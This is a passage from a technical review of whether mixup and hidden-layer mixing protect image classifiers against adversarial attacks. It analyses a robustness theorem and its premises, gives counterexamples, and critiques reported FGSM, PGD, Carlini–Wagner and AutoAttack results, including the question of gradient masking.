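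This account puts input mixing, hidden-layer mixing and output mixing in one family, and comparing them shows where the smoothing comes from. ProbMix evaluates the network only at real training inputs, so its loss does not directly constrain the predictions in between. A non-linear network could have a low loss and still change its prediction abruptly halfway between an image of a cat and one of a dog. Input mixing constrains the whole network along the line between two inputs, and hidden-layer mixing constrains the layers above the mixing point along the line between the inputs' hidden representations. El-Laham and colleagues tested ProbMix on tabular data and stock prices, where it usually estimated uncertainty better than mixup, but they did not test it against attacks.

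### Average cases and worst cases

Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model for the worst data distribution within a set distance $\rho$ of the training data. Adversarial training is a special case, in which the distribution can change only by moving each input by up to a fixed distance. Hanselle and colleagues place mixup in the same framework, as a method with no worst-case step.

In linear least squares, small worst-case shifts in the inputs add a penalty proportional to the size of the weights times the average error, whereas mixup on its own changes nothing. Adding Gaussian noise to the mixtures is equivalent to using noise with a larger variance without mixing, 1.5 times as large at α = 1.

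For neural networks, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, approximate the worst-case loss for small $\rho$ by

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \ell(f(x_i), y_i) + \rho \left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i} \|\nabla_x \ell(f(x_i), y_i)\|^q \right)^{1/q},$$

where $q$ depends on how one measures the distance between distributions. The second part penalises large input gradients of the loss in every direction, including directions in which the training data never vary. They applied this penalty to mixed examples. If mixup already kept these gradients small, adding the penalty should have made little difference.

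Adding a direct penalty on gradients to mixup nearly halved calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. For an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, it was 3.3% with ordinary training, 14.0% with mixup and 7.5% with mixup plus the penalty. Accuracy rose slightly, from 95.6% with mixup alone to 96.0% with the penalty. On images with blur, noise and other common corruptions, the penalty raised the accuracy of the mixup network from 79.3% to 80.8% but lowered that of a manifold mixup network from 78.7% to 78.0%. Hu and colleagues did not run adversarial attacks. Their results suggest that a gradient penalty can remove a good deal of the sensitivity to the input that remains after mixup.

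## Whether a smoother classifier is a safer one

Mixup makes a network's confidence change gradually along the lines between training examples, but an attacker can move an input in any direction. In 2020, Zhang, Deng and colleagues proved a theorem which implies that a classifier with a low mixup loss also has a low loss under attack, as long as the attack is small enough. How much protection this gives depends on how large an attack the theorem covers and on whether real networks satisfy its premises.

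### The theorem

The theorem covers classifiers with two classes that get every training example right. It compares two approximate losses:

$$\tilde{L}_{\text{mix}} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde{\ell}_{\text{adv}}\big(x_i, y_i;\; \varepsilon_{\text{mix}} \sqrt{d}\big), \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{mix}} = R \cdot c_x \cdot \mathbb{E}[1-\lambda].$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\tilde{L}_{\text{mix}}$ is the second-order approximation of the mixup loss, which is the ordinary training loss plus the three penalties.
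- $\tilde{\ell}_{\text{adv}}(x_i, y_i; \eta)$ is a second-order approximation of the highest loss that an attacker can cause by moving $x_i$ a distance of at most $\eta$, under the ℓ2 measure.
- $d$ is the number of input values, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.
- $\mathbb{E}[1-\lambda]$ is the average share of the distance that an example moves towards its partner, the same quantity as $\mathbb{E}[a]$ earlier. It is 1/3 at α = 1.
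- $c_x$ describes the size of the inputs. Every training input must have a length of at least $c_x\sqrt{d}$, so $c_x$ is at most the root-mean-square input value of the faintest image.
- $R$ is the alignment between inputs and gradients. For each training example, take the cosine of the angle between the input $x_i$ and the gradient of the score at $x_i$, and ignore its sign. $R$ is the smallest of these values.

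An attacker who may change each value by up to $\varepsilon_{\text{mix}}$ can move the input a Euclidean distance of at most $\varepsilon_{\text{mix}}\sqrt{d}$. The theorem therefore also covers ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of $\varepsilon_{\text{mix}}$.

### The proof for logistic regression

Take a logistic regression without an intercept, $f(x) = \theta \cdot x$, and let $p_i$ be the predicted probability of class 1. An attacker who moves an input by $\delta$ changes its score by $\theta \cdot \delta$. Among all moves of length $\eta$, the one parallel to $\theta$ changes the score most, by $\eta\|\theta\|$, so the approximate loss under attack is

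$$\tilde{\ell}_{\text{adv}} = \ell(x_i, y_i) + \eta\, |p_i - y_i|\, \|\theta\| + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, p_i(1-p_i)\, \|\theta\|^2.$$

The proof matches the last two terms with two of mixup's penalties. It assumes that the training inputs average to zero, so that the gradient penalty becomes

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[1-\lambda]}{n} \sum_i (y_i - p_i)\, \theta \cdot x_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}[1-\lambda]}{n} \sum_i |p_i - y_i|\, |\theta \cdot x_i|.$$

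The two sides are equal because $y_i - p_i$ and $\theta \cdot x_i$ have the same sign whenever the classifier is right. $|\theta \cdot x_i|$ is $\|\theta\|$ times the length of $x_i$ times the absolute cosine of the angle between them, so it is at least $\|\theta\| \cdot c_x\sqrt{d} \cdot R$. The gradient penalty is therefore at least as large as the middle term of the attack loss at distance $\varepsilon_{\text{mix}}\sqrt{d}$.

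The squared-gradient penalty covers the last term in a similar way and is somewhat larger than necessary. It contains the average of $(1-\lambda)^2$, which is 1/6 at α = 1, while matching the attack loss takes only the square of the average of $1-\lambda$, which is 1/9. It also contains the spread of the other training inputs, which the proof drops. The curvature penalty is zero for a linear model.

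For a linear model, the bound holds without the approximations. The logistic loss is convex, so its average over mixup's moves is at least the loss after the average move. With centred data, the average move takes $x_i$ towards the origin, to $(1 - \mathbb{E}[1-\lambda])\,x_i$. The model has no intercept, so its decision boundary passes through the origin, and the average move therefore lowers the example's score, as an attack would.

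### A radius that depends on the margin

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, studied the same alignment for another reason. They wanted to explain why the gradients of robust networks resemble the input image. For a linear classifier without an intercept, they showed that the distance from an input to the decision boundary is

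$$\rho(x) = \frac{|\theta \cdot x|}{\|\theta\|} = \|x\| \cdot |\cos(\theta, x)|.$$

The theorem's radius for each example is at most $\mathbb{E}[1-\lambda]$ times this distance. At α = 1, the radius is at most a third of the example's margin, and it stays below half the margin for any α. An attack of that size can never change the prediction for a training example, whether or not the classifier was trained with mixup.

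The theorem adds a limit on the loss, which also depends on confidence. An attack that moves an input a third of the way to the boundary lowers its score by a third. Multiplying all the weights by 10 makes the loss after such an attack much smaller but doesn't move the boundary.

### From linear models to ReLU networks

Zhang, Deng and colleagues extend the proof to fully connected networks with ReLU units or max-pooling and no bias terms (the constants that a layer adds to its outputs). While the same units stay active, such a network only multiplies its input by fixed matrices. Almost everywhere, its score therefore satisfies

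$$f(x) = \nabla f(x) \cdot x \qquad \text{and} \qquad \nabla^2 f(x) = 0.$$

The rest of the proof is the same, with the gradient $\nabla f(x_i)$ in place of $\theta$. But the exact argument from convexity no longer works, because the score is not linear along the path between two images.

Real networks usually have biases, and Etmann and colleagues showed that these add a second term to $f(x) = \nabla f(x) \cdot x$. They also derived an upper bound, made up of an alignment term and a bias term, on the estimated distance to the boundary. They trained image classifiers with input-gradient penalties of varying strength. On ImageNet, the alignment term made up less than 55% of the bound in the least robust network and almost 85% in the most robust one. Alignment had no visible correlation with the estimated distance for individual ImageNet images, although the correlation was strong for handwritten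 digits. Alignment therefore seems to be a poor guide to an individual image's margin in large networks.

Zero curvature is also of limited help, because an attack may cross the sharp bends between a ReLU network's linear pieces. Etmann and colleagues note that the region around an input where a network is exactly linear usually ends before the decision boundary. Still, distances estimated from the gradient alone correlated closely with those that a strong attack found, so a linear approximation can be useful over that distance. The researchers suspect that their gradient penalty made the ImageNet networks more linear, which may partly explain the correlation.

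### The other premises

Most networks reach the required perfect training accuracy, but networks trained with strong mixing may not, as the experiments on ImageNet and on randomised CIFAR-10 labels showed. For a misclassified example, the gradient penalty in the proof becomes negative. Moving the example towards the average input then lowers its loss, while an attack would raise it.

The zero average appears in the proofs but not in the theorem. Subtracting the average image from every input makes the average zero, but the argument also needs the decision boundary to pass through that average, and a model with an intercept doesn't guarantee this. If nine in ten training images are cats, the average image may lie well inside the cat region. Moving a borderline cat image towards the average then takes it further from the dog region.

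The theorem also relates approximations of the mixup and adversarial losses rather than the losses themselves. The mixup approximation, which expands around the original examples, was inaccurate even for one-dimensional logistic regression. The adversarial approximation is too low for confident predictions. If an example has a score of 10 and an attack reduces it by a third, the true loss is 0.0013, but the second-order formula gives 0.00045.

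Zhang, Deng and colleagues also tested their approximation of the loss under attack, using the same two models and crescent-shaped data as for the mixup loss. The approximate and true losses stayed close for attacks of length 0.5. But the data were two-dimensional, and an image has far more directions to attack.

### How large the radius is

The only measured values of $R$ in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* come from a toy problem with 100 random points in 10 dimensions. In a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 50 units, $R$ rose from 0.00002 to 0.061 during training. Several individual points had alignments above 0.8.

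As an illustration only, suppose that a CIFAR-10 network had the same $R$, that $c_x$ were 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and that α were 1. The radius would be

$$\varepsilon_{\text{mix}} = 0.061 \times 0.25 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.0051 \approx \frac{1.3}{255}.$$

That is about a sixth of the standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The corresponding ℓ2 radius is 0.28, a little over half the common budget of 0.5. Stronger mixing can't help much, because $\mathbb{E}[1-\lambda]$ never exceeds 1/2, and even that value would give only 1.9/255. To reach 8/255 at α = 1, every training image would need an alignment of at least 0.38.

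Both assumed values are probably generous. $c_x$ has to hold even for the faintest image in the training set. Alignment also tends to be smaller in high dimensions. Two unrelated directions have a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.32 in 10 dimensions and 0.018 in 3,072. $R$ is also the minimum over 50,000 images.

However, a single badly aligned image determines $R$, and most images would individually have a larger radius. An image with an alignment of 0.8 would get 17/255 under the same assumptions. Zhang, Deng and colleagues also prove a version that replaces the minimum with a constant that depends on how many inputs exceed an alignment threshold. This version needs further conditions, mainly that the best classifiers all point in roughly similar directions.

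They expect $R$ to grow during training. Once every example is correct, the loss keeps falling as the scores grow, and each score is the product of the gradient's length, the input's length and the alignment. Better alignment increases that product, but so does a longer gradient, which doesn't increase the margin. The toy experiment shows that alignment can grow even without weight decay, when nothing limits the gradient's length. It doesn't show that alignment grows in image networks, or that mixup increases it more than ordinary training does.

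### Directions that the training data never vary in

A small example shows why a low mixup loss can't guarantee a margin. Suppose the training set has one cat at (−1, 0) and one dog at (1, 0), and the score for dog is

$$f(x) = x_1 + k\,x_2.$$

Every mixture has a second coordinate of 0, so $k$ has no effect on the mixup loss. But the distance from each example to the boundary is $1/\sqrt{1+k^2}$, which shrinks towards zero as $k$ grows. When $k$ is large, an attacker can cross the boundary with a tiny change in the second coordinate.

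The alignment is also $1/\sqrt{1+k^2}$, so the theorem's radius shrinks in the same proportion. The table gives exact losses at α = 1.

| $k$ | Mixup loss | Distance to boundary | Theorem's radius | Loss under attack at that radius | Loss under attack at a fixed radius of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.440 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.414 | 0.403 |
| 1 | 0.440 | 0.707 | 0.236 | 0.414 | 0.446 |
| 10 | 0.440 | 0.100 | 0.033 | 0.414 | 2.14 |
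| 100 | 0.440 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.414 | 29.0 |

The bound holds in every row, since 0.440 is greater than 0.414, but it gives no reason to choose the first classifier over the last. The final column shows that adversarial training with a fixed budget would strongly favour the first.

Chidambaram and colleagues make the same point for any linear model. They split the weights into a part in the span of the training data and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part affects neither the mixup loss nor the ordinary training loss, so mixup is no worse than ordinary training here, but it adds no protection. Only something else, such as weight decay, can push $k$ towards a small value.

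Real images probably vary slightly in almost every direction, which weakens the example but doesn't remove the problem. If the second coordinate varied by about 0.01 between images, a weight of $k = 10$ would typically change the scores of the mixtures by 0.1 or less. The mixup loss would hardly change, but the boundary would still be only about 0.1 away. Natural images contain many patterns of this kind, such as fine checkerboards, that have little effect on training images but that an attacker can add freely.

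In a ReLU network, the radius may not shrink along with the margin. Keep the same two examples and let the score be

$$f(x) = x_1 - 100 \max\big(0,\; x_2 - 0.1\,|x_1|\big).$$

A ReLU network without biases can compute this function. The second part is zero at both examples and all their mixtures, so the mixup loss is again 0.440. At the dog, the gradient points along the input, which gives the highest possible alignment, 1, and a radius of 1/3. All the theorem's premises hold, but raising the second coordinate past 0.1 activates the second part, and the score soon falls below zero. The boundary is 0.11 from the dog, well inside the supposedly safe radius.

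An attack of length 1/3 on the dog causes a true loss of about 22.5, whereas the second-order formula gives 0.41. The theorem is still correct about approximations, but its conclusion is false for this network's true losses. The function is contrived, and training might never produce such a steep bend so close to an example. However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* found that networks bend more often along attack directions than along random ones, so unseen bends are a realistic concern.

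### A floor under the mixup loss

For a bound on the adversarial loss to be useful, the quantity above it must be able to become small. The exact mixup loss can't, because no prediction fits a soft label with zero cross-entropy. Liu and colleagues proved that with $C$ equally common classes and α = 1,

$$L_{\text{mix}} \geq \frac{C-1}{2C}.$$

With $C$ classes, a fraction $(C-1)/C$ of the random pairs combine different classes. The best possible prediction for such a pair is its soft label, which still gives a loss of 1/2 nat (the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms) on average over all mixing weights. Pairs from the same class can reach zero loss. The lowest possible average loss is therefore 0.25 nats with two classes and 0.45 nats with ten.

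A two-class example that an attack has pushed across the boundary has a loss of at least $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the average loss under attack is at most 0.25, up to 0.25/0.69, or 36%, of the examples could still be misclassified. The bound could therefore guarantee a robust accuracy of only 64% on the training set, at the theorem's small radius, even if it held for the true losses of a network that had reached the floor.

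The bound is also loose where the mixup loss is lowest. With examples at −1 and 1 in one dimension, this happens at a slope of about 3.5. The mixup loss there is 0.27, while the loss under attack at the theorem's radius is only 0.09. Most of the mixup loss there comes from the soft labels, which are unrelated to attacks.

Weaker mixing lowers the floor but also reduces the radius. At α = 0.2, the two-class floor falls to 0.11, while $\mathbb{E}[1-\lambda]$ drops from 1/3 to 1/7. The approximate loss in the theorem has no such floor, but only because its penalties vanish for a confident model, which is the defect described earlier.

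### What the theorem supports

Zhang, Deng and colleagues conclude only that mixup by itself can improve robustness against small attacks. They leave protection against larger, multi-step attacks to future work on combining mixup with adversarial training. *Interpolated Adversarial Training* (2019) contains a similar approximate bound for mixtures of adversarial examples, in which mixing adds a data-dependent radius to the perturbation budget used in training.

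The small radius is consistent with that claim. The mechanism in the theorem is also real, since mixup penalises a score that falls quickly from an example towards the centre of the data. If an attack moves the example partly in that direction, a network trained with mixup should be somewhat harder to fool.

Their link between small attacks and single-step attacks is harder to defend. They write that small attacks "tend to be single-step attacks", but an attacker chooses the number of steps and the budget separately. A bound on the worst loss within a radius would apply equally to FGSM and PGD, so the theorem can't explain why a network would resist FGSM but fail against PGD at the same budget, as networks trained with mixup do in practice.

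### Hidden-layer mixing

The 2020 robustness theorem covers only input mixing. The flattening theorem for manifold mixup does not fill this gap. It describes compact, well-separated classes, but it assumes that the lower layers, or encoder, can compute any function, and it restricts their output only at the training examples.

Even when the mixing loss is at its minimum, a tiny change to an image can change its classification. Suppose an encoder sends every training dog to the ideal point for dogs and every other possible image, including the training cats, to the ideal point for cats. The loss is then at its minimum and the classes are perfectly flat, but changing one pixel of a training dog by any amount gets it classified as a cat. A real encoder is continuous, so it can't jump like this, but the flattening theorem doesn't limit how steep it can be.

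Lim and colleagues later proved a bound that does include hidden-layer mixing, with or without added noise. Its radius for example $i$, when mixing takes place at a single layer $k$, is

$$\mathbb{E}[1-\lambda] \cdot r_i \cdot c_k \sqrt{d_k} \cdot \frac{\|\nabla_k f(g_k(x_i))\|}{\|\nabla f(x_i)\|}.$$

Here $r_i$, $c_k$ and $d_k$ are the alignment, size and dimension of the hidden representations. The final fraction converts a distance in the hidden layer into a distance at the input. If the encoder is twice as sensitive at $x_i$ in the relevant direction, the same hidden distance corresponds to half the input distance, so the radius halves.

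The bound requires premises like those of the 2020 theorem, applied to the hidden layer. One is that the hidden representations average to zero. The outputs of a ReLU layer are never negative, so they average to zero only if they are all zero.

The fraction also measures the encoder's slope only at the training examples themselves. Suppose there is a cat at −1 and a dog at 1, and the encoder leaves both values unchanged. The layers above it use the hidden value directly as the score for dog, so the manifold mixup loss is the same whatever the encoder does elsewhere. Three encoders that satisfy these conditions give very different results at α = 1:

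| Encoder | Slope at the examples | Radius from the formula | Actual distance from dog to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Steep near the examples, gentle between them | 10 | 0.03 | 1 |
| Gentle near the examples, steep between 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.15 |

The last encoder gets the largest radius, longer than the distance between the cat and the dog, even though its boundary is the closest to the dog. Lim and colleagues derived the formula for very small moves, and it can be badly wrong for moves as long as those in manifold mixup.

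Verma and colleagues did not expect full protection either. They point out that manifold mixup trains a network only along the directions between examples, so it shouldn't make the network robust to attacks that can use any direction. They hypothesised only that some mixed representations overlap with those of adversarial examples, which would force an attacker to search more widely and use more computation. This is plausible, but neither theorem proves it.

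## What attacks show when mixing is the only defence

In the 2017 paper that introduced mixup, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues attacked a network trained with it and found that mixup helped a good deal against a one-step attack but hardly at all against a ten-step attack. Most later tests showed the same pattern, and in a 2026 test with AutoAttack, mixup made face classifiers easier to fool.

### The first test, on ImageNet

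The researchers trained three 101-layer networks on ImageNet, two in the ordinary way and one with mixup. They attacked them with FGSM and with an iterative version that takes ten equal steps, much like PGD without the random start. Both attacks could change each pixel value by up to 4 levels out of 255. In the white-box tests, each attack used the gradients of the network under attack. In the transfer tests, the researchers generated adversarial examples with one of the ordinary networks and tried them on the other two.

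| Attack | Accuracy with ordinary training | Accuracy with mixup |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, white-box | 9.3% | 24.8% |
| Ten steps, white-box | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| FGSM, transferred | 43.0% | 54.0% |
| Ten steps, transferred | 42.7% | 59.1% |

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues describe the mixup network as 2.7 times more robust to white-box FGSM because it classified 24.8% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 9.3% for the ordinarily trained network. By the same measure it was about four times more robust to the ten-step attack, although both networks got almost every image wrong. When a prediction counted as correct if the right class was among the five most probable, mixup did worse than ordinary training under the ten-step attack, with 4.2% correct compared with 6.6%.

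The transfer results look better, with gains of 11 and 16 points, but the comparison favours mixup because all the adversarial examples came from an ordinary network. Tests by Mądry and colleagues showed that such examples tend to transfer best to networks trained the same way. An attacker who knew about the defence would train a substitute with mixup too, and the 2017 paper does not include that test.

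### FGSM on smaller images

Verma and colleagues ran white-box FGSM on networks trained with input mixing (α = 1) or hidden-layer mixing (α = 2). They used an 18-layer network for the two CIFAR datasets and a wide residual network for SVHN. The last column gives the figures they quote for adversarial training with seven-step PGD.

| Dataset | No mixing | Input mixing | Hidden-layer mixing | Adversarial training |
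|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36.3% | 71.5% | 77.5% | 56.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | not given | 40.7% | 45.0% | not given |
| SVHN | 21.5% | 57.0% | 65.9% | 72.8% |

Hidden-layer mixing's apparent 21-point lead over adversarial training on CIFAR-10 does not hold under PGD. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which scored 56.1% in that comparison, kept most of that accuracy under PGD, while networks trained with mixing alone keep almost none.

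Verma and colleagues do not state the FGSM budget. It was probably 8/255, because Kim, Choo and Song (2020) used 8/255 on CIFAR-100 in *Puzzle Mix* and say they followed the same protocol. Their method, also called Puzzle Mix, uses input gradients to find the regions of two images that matter most to the prediction, then mixes the images so that the important regions of both stay visible. The table shows their FGSM error rates converted to accuracy.

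| Dataset, network and budget | No mixing | Input mixing | Hidden-layer mixing | CutMix | Puzzle Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, wide 28-layer, 8/255 | 36.1% | 43.4% | 39.3% | 20.7% | 36.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 18-layer, 8/255 | 11.1% | 29.9% | 26.9% | 13.6% | 20.5% |
| TinyImageNet, 18-layer, 4/255 | 8.2% | 11.3% | 10.8% | 12.8% | 7.5% |

Hidden-layer mixing resisted FGSM slightly less well than input mixing in all three settings, the reverse of what Verma and colleagues found. The gain over ordinary training ranged from 19 points for input mixing on the 18-layer CIFAR-100 network to 3 points on TinyImageNet. The TinyImageNet networks used α = 0.2, because stronger mixing lowers clean accuracy too much on that dataset. This supports the earlier suspicion that the large gains on CIFAR-10 depend on mixing that is too strong for harder tasks.

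Clean accuracy did not reliably predict accuracy under FGSM. Puzzle Mix had the lowest clean error in every setting but never the highest accuracy under attack. Compared with ordinary training, CutMix raised the wide network's clean accuracy by almost 4 points but lowered its accuracy under FGSM by 15 points.

Greenewald and colleagues tested k-mixup, which pairs each example with a closer partner, under FGSM at six budgets on CIFAR-10. They averaged 30 runs for each figure. Four of the budgets are enough to show the pattern:

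| Budget | Ordinary mixup (k = 1) | k = 2 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/255 | 78.5% | 79.5% | 78.0% |
| 2/255 | 66.0% | 70.2% | 64.2% |
| 8/255 | 48.6% | 57.3% | 50.3% |
| 16/255 | 23.7% | 26.2% | 26.2% |

Matching examples in sets of two improved accuracy over ordinary mixup at every attack budget, by up to 8.6 points. Larger sets helped less, and on the handwritten digits of MNIST they lowered accuracy at the larger budgets. At a budget of 16/255, MNIST accuracy was 77.1% with ordinary mixup and 69.3% with sets of eight (k = 8). Greenewald and colleagues did not include a network without mixing, so their figures don't show whether mixing itself helped.

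The stated reason for leaving out PGD is that iterative attacks are "significantly more effective, making performance improvements seem less relevant in practice". This is backwards, because a more effective attack gives a tighter bound on true robust accuracy and is therefore more informative. An improvement that disappears under PGD is not an improvement in robustness.

FGSM figures also differ widely between research groups. For input mixing on CIFAR-10, Greenewald and colleagues found 48.6% at a budget of 8/255, while Verma and colleagues found 71.5%, probably at the same budget. Verma and colleagues trained for longer, which may explain part of the gap, but 23 points is as large as many of the reported gains.

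### What is left under PGD

Verma and colleagues also tried PGD and report, without figures, that hidden-layer mixing did not significantly improve robustness to it. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2022) later supplied figures in *Robust Representation via Dynamic Feature Aggregation*, where they retrained networks with both kinds of mixing and ran several attacks on them. The table shows accuracy for a wide 28-layer network on CIFAR-10. The network in the last column was trained with a variant of adversarial training that needs less compute.

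| Attack | No mixing | Input mixing | Hidden-layer mixing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% | 92.2% |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 38.0% | 60.2% | 59.3% | 49.0% |
| PGD, 8 steps, 4/255 | 0.9% | 4.0% | 8.0% | 66.8% |
| PGD, 16 steps, 4/255 | 0.3% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 66.4% |

PGD caused the model to misclassify nearly every image here, even with half the perturbation budget of FGSM. Input mixing improved accuracy over ordinary training by 22 points under FGSM, but by less than 1 point under 16 steps of PGD. Hidden-layer mixing improved it by 21 points under FGSM and 2.7 under PGD. The small advantage under PGD may be real, and it would fit the small radius that theory predicts, but it offers no useful protection.

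On CIFAR-100, accuracy under a 16-step attack was 0.4% without mixing, 0.1% with input mixing and 0.5% with hidden-layer mixing. On TinyImageNet, all three networks scored below 1%, and neither kind of mixing improved accuracy even under FGSM.

Kim and colleagues also ran PGD and report that Puzzle Mix did better than the other mixing methods. However, they had trained the Puzzle Mix network in that comparison partly on adversarial examples, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of mixing.

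Amerehi and Healy (2024), in *Label Augmentation for Neural Networks Robustness*, reached a more favourable conclusion about mixup. They trained five kinds of network on CIFAR-10, including a Swin Transformer (a type of vision transformer), for 25 passes through the data. Mixup gave lower error than ordinary training under both FGSM and 40-step PGD, at ℓ∞ budgets of 0.03 and 0.3.

Amerehi and Healy's attacks were probably too weak to support this. A budget of 0.3 is about 77/255, nearly ten times the standard one. Their own method trains on ordinary image distortions, with labels that also name the distortion, and uses no adversarial examples. Yet one of their networks classified 32% of images correctly under PGD, apparently at the larger budget, and on average the method beat adversarial training with PGD. Accuracy that high at such a large budget, without adversarial training, most likely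 means that PGD's search for adversarial examples got stuck.

### Whether the FGSM gains are gradient masking

A large gain under FGSM that disappears under PGD is a reason to suspect gradient masking. Verma and colleagues tested for it by running PGD with no limit on the size of the perturbation, a check that Athalye and colleagues had recommended. After 200 steps of size 0.01, accuracy was 1% with input mixing and 0% with hidden-layer mixing. Verma and colleagues took this as evidence that gradient masking was not the main reason for their results.

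The check rules out severe gradient masking in the mixed networks. If their gradients were zero or pointed in random directions, as in some of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke, even an unlimited attack would have trouble finding adversarial examples.

But an unlimited attack is a very easy test to pass. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, 200 steps of 0.01 can move a value by up to 2, twice the full range. The attacker can turn the image into something else entirely, so the gradients only have to be roughly right over a long path. Passing the test does not show that the first gradient, the only one FGSM uses, is a good guide to what happens within 8/255.

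A one-dimensional example makes the difference clear. Suppose that the input is 0, the attacker's budget is 1, and the correct class leads its rival by

$$s(x) = 1 - 5x + 5x^2.$$

The lead is 1 at the original input, $x = 0$, falls to −0.25 at $x = 0.5$ and returns to 1 at $x = 1$. The slope at the start is −5, so FGSM increases $x$. It takes the full step to $x = 1$, where the classifier is correct again, so the attack fails. PGD with steps of 0.1 succeeds at its third step, where the lead is −0.05. With no limit on the perturbation, PGD follows the same path and also succeeds. The classifier therefore passes the check that an unlimited attack should succeed, and it resists FGSM, even though an adversarial example lies well inside the budget.

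The CIFAR-10 results of Liu, Ji and colleagues show that FGSM misses many adversarial examples in real networks. With input mixing, 60.2% of the test images survived FGSM at 8/255, but only 1.2% survived PGD at 4/255. Any change within 4/255 is also within 8/255, so at least 59% of the images had an adversarial example within 8/255 that FGSM did not find. Without mixing, the figure is about 38%. Mixing made FGSM miss many more adversarial examples but removed very few of them.

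If gradient masking means any apparent robustness caused by misleading gradients, then nearly all of the FGSM gain is gradient masking. This masking is mild, because the gradients mislead only an attack that takes one long step. The usual warning signs are absent: PGD beats FGSM, white-box attacks on ImageNet beat transferred ones, and larger perturbation budgets reduce accuracy in the tests by Greenewald and colleagues. Verma and colleagues were right that a competent attacker can still use their networks' gradients, but the 77.5% doesn't measure robustness.

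They had also suggested that mixing might force an attacker to search more widely and use more computation. It does in a narrow sense, since 16 steps of PGD take 16 gradient computations and FGSM takes one. But the extra computation is trivial for an attacker, and a thorough test of an ordinary network already takes more than one step.

### A claim of PGD robustness without adversarial examples

Liu, Ji and colleagues ran their comparison to test their own method, Dynamic Feature Aggregation. They claim it is the first mixing-based training method to reach competitive robustness against strong attacks without training on adversarial examples.

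The method makes two changes to ordinary mixing. One is an extra penalty on the distance between the hidden representation of a mixed image and the average of the two original representations. If $F$ is the part of the network below the final layer, the penalty grows with the size of

$$\lambda F(x_i) + (1-\lambda) F(x_j) - F(\lambda x_i + (1-\lambda) x_j) + \sigma,$$

where $\sigma$ is a little random noise. The other change replaces the final layer with a fixed one that has one direction for each class, all perpendicular to each other. The score for a class is the cosine of the angle between its direction and the image's representation.

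The researchers also used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which has no fixed budget. It looks for a change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\|\delta\|^2 + c \cdot m(x + \delta),$$

where $m$ is the lead of the correct class over its nearest rival, or zero once the rival is ahead. A larger $c$ makes the attack accept larger changes. These are the CIFAR-10 results:

| Training method | FGSM, 8/255 | PGD, 8 steps, 4/255 | PGD, 16 steps, 4/255 | Carlini–Wagner, c = 0.01 | Carlini–Wagner, c = 0.05 |
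|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 38.0% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 11.1% | 0.4% |
| Hidden-layer mixing | 59.3% | 8.0% | 3.0% | 51.5% | 11.1% |
| Hidden-layer mixing with the fixed final layer | 38.8% | 5.8% | 4.4% | 69.1% | 54.0% |
| Dynamic Feature Aggregation | 74.2% | 32.1% | 22.1% | 81.4% | 74.7% |
| Adversarial training | 49.0% | 66.8% | 66.4% | 87.1% | 67.2% |

Accuracy under PGD is far higher than with plain mixing, but the attack had not converged. Doubling the number of steps cut accuracy from 32.1% to 22.1%, whereas the adversarially trained network lost only 0.4 points. More steps would probably have lowered accuracy further. On CIFAR-100 the decline was smaller, from 8.2% to 7.4%, so the method may provide some real protection, but adversarial training scored about 36% there.

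The Carlini–Wagner figures probably overstate robustness. The scores are cosines with perpendicular directions, so the correct class can never lead by more than 1.41. The attack minimises the squared ℓ2 length of the change plus $c$ times a term based on this lead. If it used the scores directly, then at $c = 0.05$ it could reduce the second part by at most 0.07. Any change longer than 0.27 would add more to the first part than it could remove from the second, so the attack would never return one. In an ordinary network a lead of 10 is possible, and the same setting would allow a length of about 0.7. The fixed final layer would therefore restrict the attack to smaller changes without making the network more robust.

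The third row of the table supports this explanation. Adding only the fixed final layer to hidden-layer mixing raised accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack at $c = 0.05$ from 11% to 54%, but it hardly changed accuracy under 16 steps of PGD and lowered it under FGSM. The same problem may inflate the measured robustness of plain mixing to a lesser degree, since soft labels discourage the network from giving one class a large lead.

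Minimising the penalty used by Liu, Ji and colleagues can't enforce a limit on how quickly the representation changes with the input, although they also offer a proof that it enforces any chosen limit. Ignoring the noise, the penalty is zero whenever $F$ is linear, and a linear $F$ can multiply every input by 1,000.

The evaluation did not include AutoAttack, gradient-free attacks or attacks designed for the method. The 22% is therefore a loose upper bound on accuracy under attack at half the standard perturbation budget.

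### AutoAttack on face classifiers

In *Confidently Wrong*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied model inversion, in which an attacker uses a trained network to reconstruct images that resemble its private training data. They trained face classifiers with input mixing at α = 2.5 and found it a strong defence against this attack. To see whether the defence had a drawback, they also ran AutoAttack at three very small ℓ∞ budgets.

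The classifiers were two standard image networks, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121, pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on photographs of 530 people (FaceScrub) or 1,000 people (CelebA). The table shows robust accuracy at the two larger budgets.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary training, 0.0005 | Mixup, 0.0005 | Ordinary training, 0.0025 | Mixup, 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub, ResNet-152 | 84.7% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 0% |
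| FaceScrub, DenseNet-121 | 94.5% | 85.8% | 26.0% | 0% |
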